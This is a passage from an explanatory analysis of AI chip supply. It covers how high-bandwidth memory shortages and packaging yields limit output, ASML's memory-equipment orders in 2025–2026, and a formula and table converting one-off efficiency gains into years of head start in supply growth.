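Extra processors add to supply only if there is enough memory and packaging for them. Each of the B200's two chips comes with four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the earlier yield example, the number of working processors per wafer rose from 42 to 51, which would raise the number of stacks needed from 168 to 204. If memory makers could supply only 10% more stacks than before, the plant could finish only 46 of the 51 processors until more memory arrived. Supply would rise by about 10%, although yield had risen by 21%.

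Memory makers were in this position in 2026. In April they told ASML that they had sold out for the year and that shortages would last beyond it. They accounted for €15.5 billion of ASML's €38.8 billion order backlog at the end of 2025, according to heise. In July 2026, ASML expected its sales of machines for memory to grow by more than 75% that year. Much of that equipment is for very large new fabs that will open in phases over several years.

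HBM also takes more wafers than ordinary memory, about three times as many for the same number of bits according to Micron, one of the three large producers. Memory makers can move wafers between the two in either direction. Fouquet and Dassen told analysts that some production had recently shifted between them because ordinary memory had become so expensive. AI companies may therefore have to pay more just to keep the wafers they have.

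Packaging was the other main bottleneck in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It should be easier to expand than memory or processor production because its patterns are much coarser and don't require EUV light. In 2025 ASML shipped its first lithography machine for advanced packaging, which it says is up to four times as productive as existing equipment.

Packaging plants can also lose fewer parts. A B200-style package has ten main components, two processors and eight memory stacks. If the plant attaches each one successfully 99% of the time, 90% of the packages work. Raising the success rate to 99.5% increases that to 95%, which gives 5% more finished products. Each failed package wastes two good processors and eight memory stacks. AI could help by finding the causes of failed joints, much as it does with defects on wafers.

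### One-off and recurring gains

If supply is already growing, a one-off gain is equivalent to a head start. For a gain g and an annual growth rate r,

head start in years = ln(1 + g)/ln(1 + r)

The next table applies this to the two growth rates used earlier, SEMI's 14% and TSMC's 25%. It assumes that each gain applies to the whole supply of AI processors and that nothing else runs short.

| Gain | Extra supply | Head start at 14% | Head start at 25% |
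|---|---|---|---|
| Machines down 7% of the time instead of 10% | 3% | 3 months | 2 months |
| EUV machines at 230 wafers an hour instead of 195 | 18% | 15 months | 9 months |
| Yield of 85% instead of 70% | 21% | 18 months | 10 months |
| A third of phone wafers moved to AI | 25% | 20 months | 12 months |

All four together would raise supply by 85%, as much as almost three years of growth at 25% a year. For an AI company that needs chips in 2027, that could matter more than any new fab. But once the gains were complete, supply would go back to growing at the old rate from a higher level. Converting old lines also gives a one-time gain, because the number of lines is limited.

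Faster EUV machines and better chip designs can bring gains year after year. The baseline already includes some of these gains, because past growth in capacity included machines that got about 7.5% faster each year. AI would raise the growth rate only by speeding up this improvement. If it doubled the pace to 15% a year, new machines would reach 450 wafers an hour in about five years instead of nine, and then stop at the same limit.

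If Davidson and colleagues are right that chip technology could still improve about a millionfold, AI could raise the growth of computing power by improving chip design for much longer than it could raise the output of existing fabs.
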